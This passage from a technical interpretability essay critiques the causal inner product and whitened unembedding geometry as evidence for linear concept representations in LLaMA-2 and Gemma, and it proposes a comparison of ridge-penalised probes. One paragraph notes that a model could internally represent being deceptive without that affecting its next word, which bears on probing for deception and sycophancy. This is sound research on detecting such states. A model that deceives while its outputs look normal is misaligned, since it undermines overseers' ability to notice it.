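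Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that near-orthogonality would appear anyway. They repeated the analysis with emotion words and found that "joy" words were almost uncorrelated with the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar results, as did an unembedding matrix of random numbers.

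The reason is partly that random directions in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4096. Whitening also pushes the vectors apart. If there were no more tokens than dimensions, it could make all their vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the network had learned. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the root-mean-square cosine between whitened unembedding vectors of equal length is about

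√((V − d)/(d(V − 1))),

which is 0.015 for LLaMA-2. Training can't change this number. It can only change which pairs lie above or below it.

A small causal inner product is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as a sign that languages are approximately separable. Larger values are more informative, but they can also have a trivial cause. The directions from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept". If the three vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5. This shared vector may explain part of the similarity between the verb concepts in LLaMA-2.

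Park, Choe and Veitch acknowledge that the ordinary dot product already makes most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2. The causal inner product does better in some cases, such as the direction from frequent to infrequent words, and in Gemma-2B they find that only the causal inner product reflects meaning. Yao and colleagues see the dispute as a question of which inner product the evidence supports, and the random-vector results suggest that orthogonality alone isn't enough to answer it.

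The criticism doesn't affect the penalty's basis-independence, which would hold even with random unembedding vectors. But basis-independence is therefore no evidence for choosing S⁻¹ over another matrix that transforms in the same way, such as one that weights tokens by frequency.

### Concepts that hardly affect the next token

Penalties from the output layer favour concepts that the model uses to choose its next word. Suppose a concept's coordinate has variance 1 in the features but only 0.01 in the unembedding vectors, and is uncorrelated with the other coordinates in both. With λ = 1, the penalised weight is about 1% of the least-squares weight, compared with half under ordinary ridge.

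A model might represent that it is being deceptive even when this doesn't affect its next word, which might be "the" either way. Golechha and colleagues point out that concepts such as truthfulness and sycophancy don't correspond to pairs of single tokens, which the definition of the causal inner product requires. We can still compute the penalty for these concepts, since S doesn't need such pairs, but the argument for using it no longer applies. I would use the penalty to test whether the model's immediate predictions depend on a concept, and be more cautious about using it to test whether the model represents the concept at all.

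There appears to be no published comparison of ordinary ridge with probes penalised by S⁻¹ or by an inverse Fisher metric. Existing comparisons with Euclidean geometry concern cosines and steering. It would be useful to fit probes to the final activations with three penalties: the identity, S⁻¹, and S⁻¹ after a random rotation of S. Each would need a wide search over λ and small training sets, where the choice of penalty matters most. The rotated version has the same uneven penalties but no connection to the model's vocabulary, so S⁻¹ would have to outperform both the rotated version and the identity to show that the unembedding vectors carry useful information about where concepts lie.
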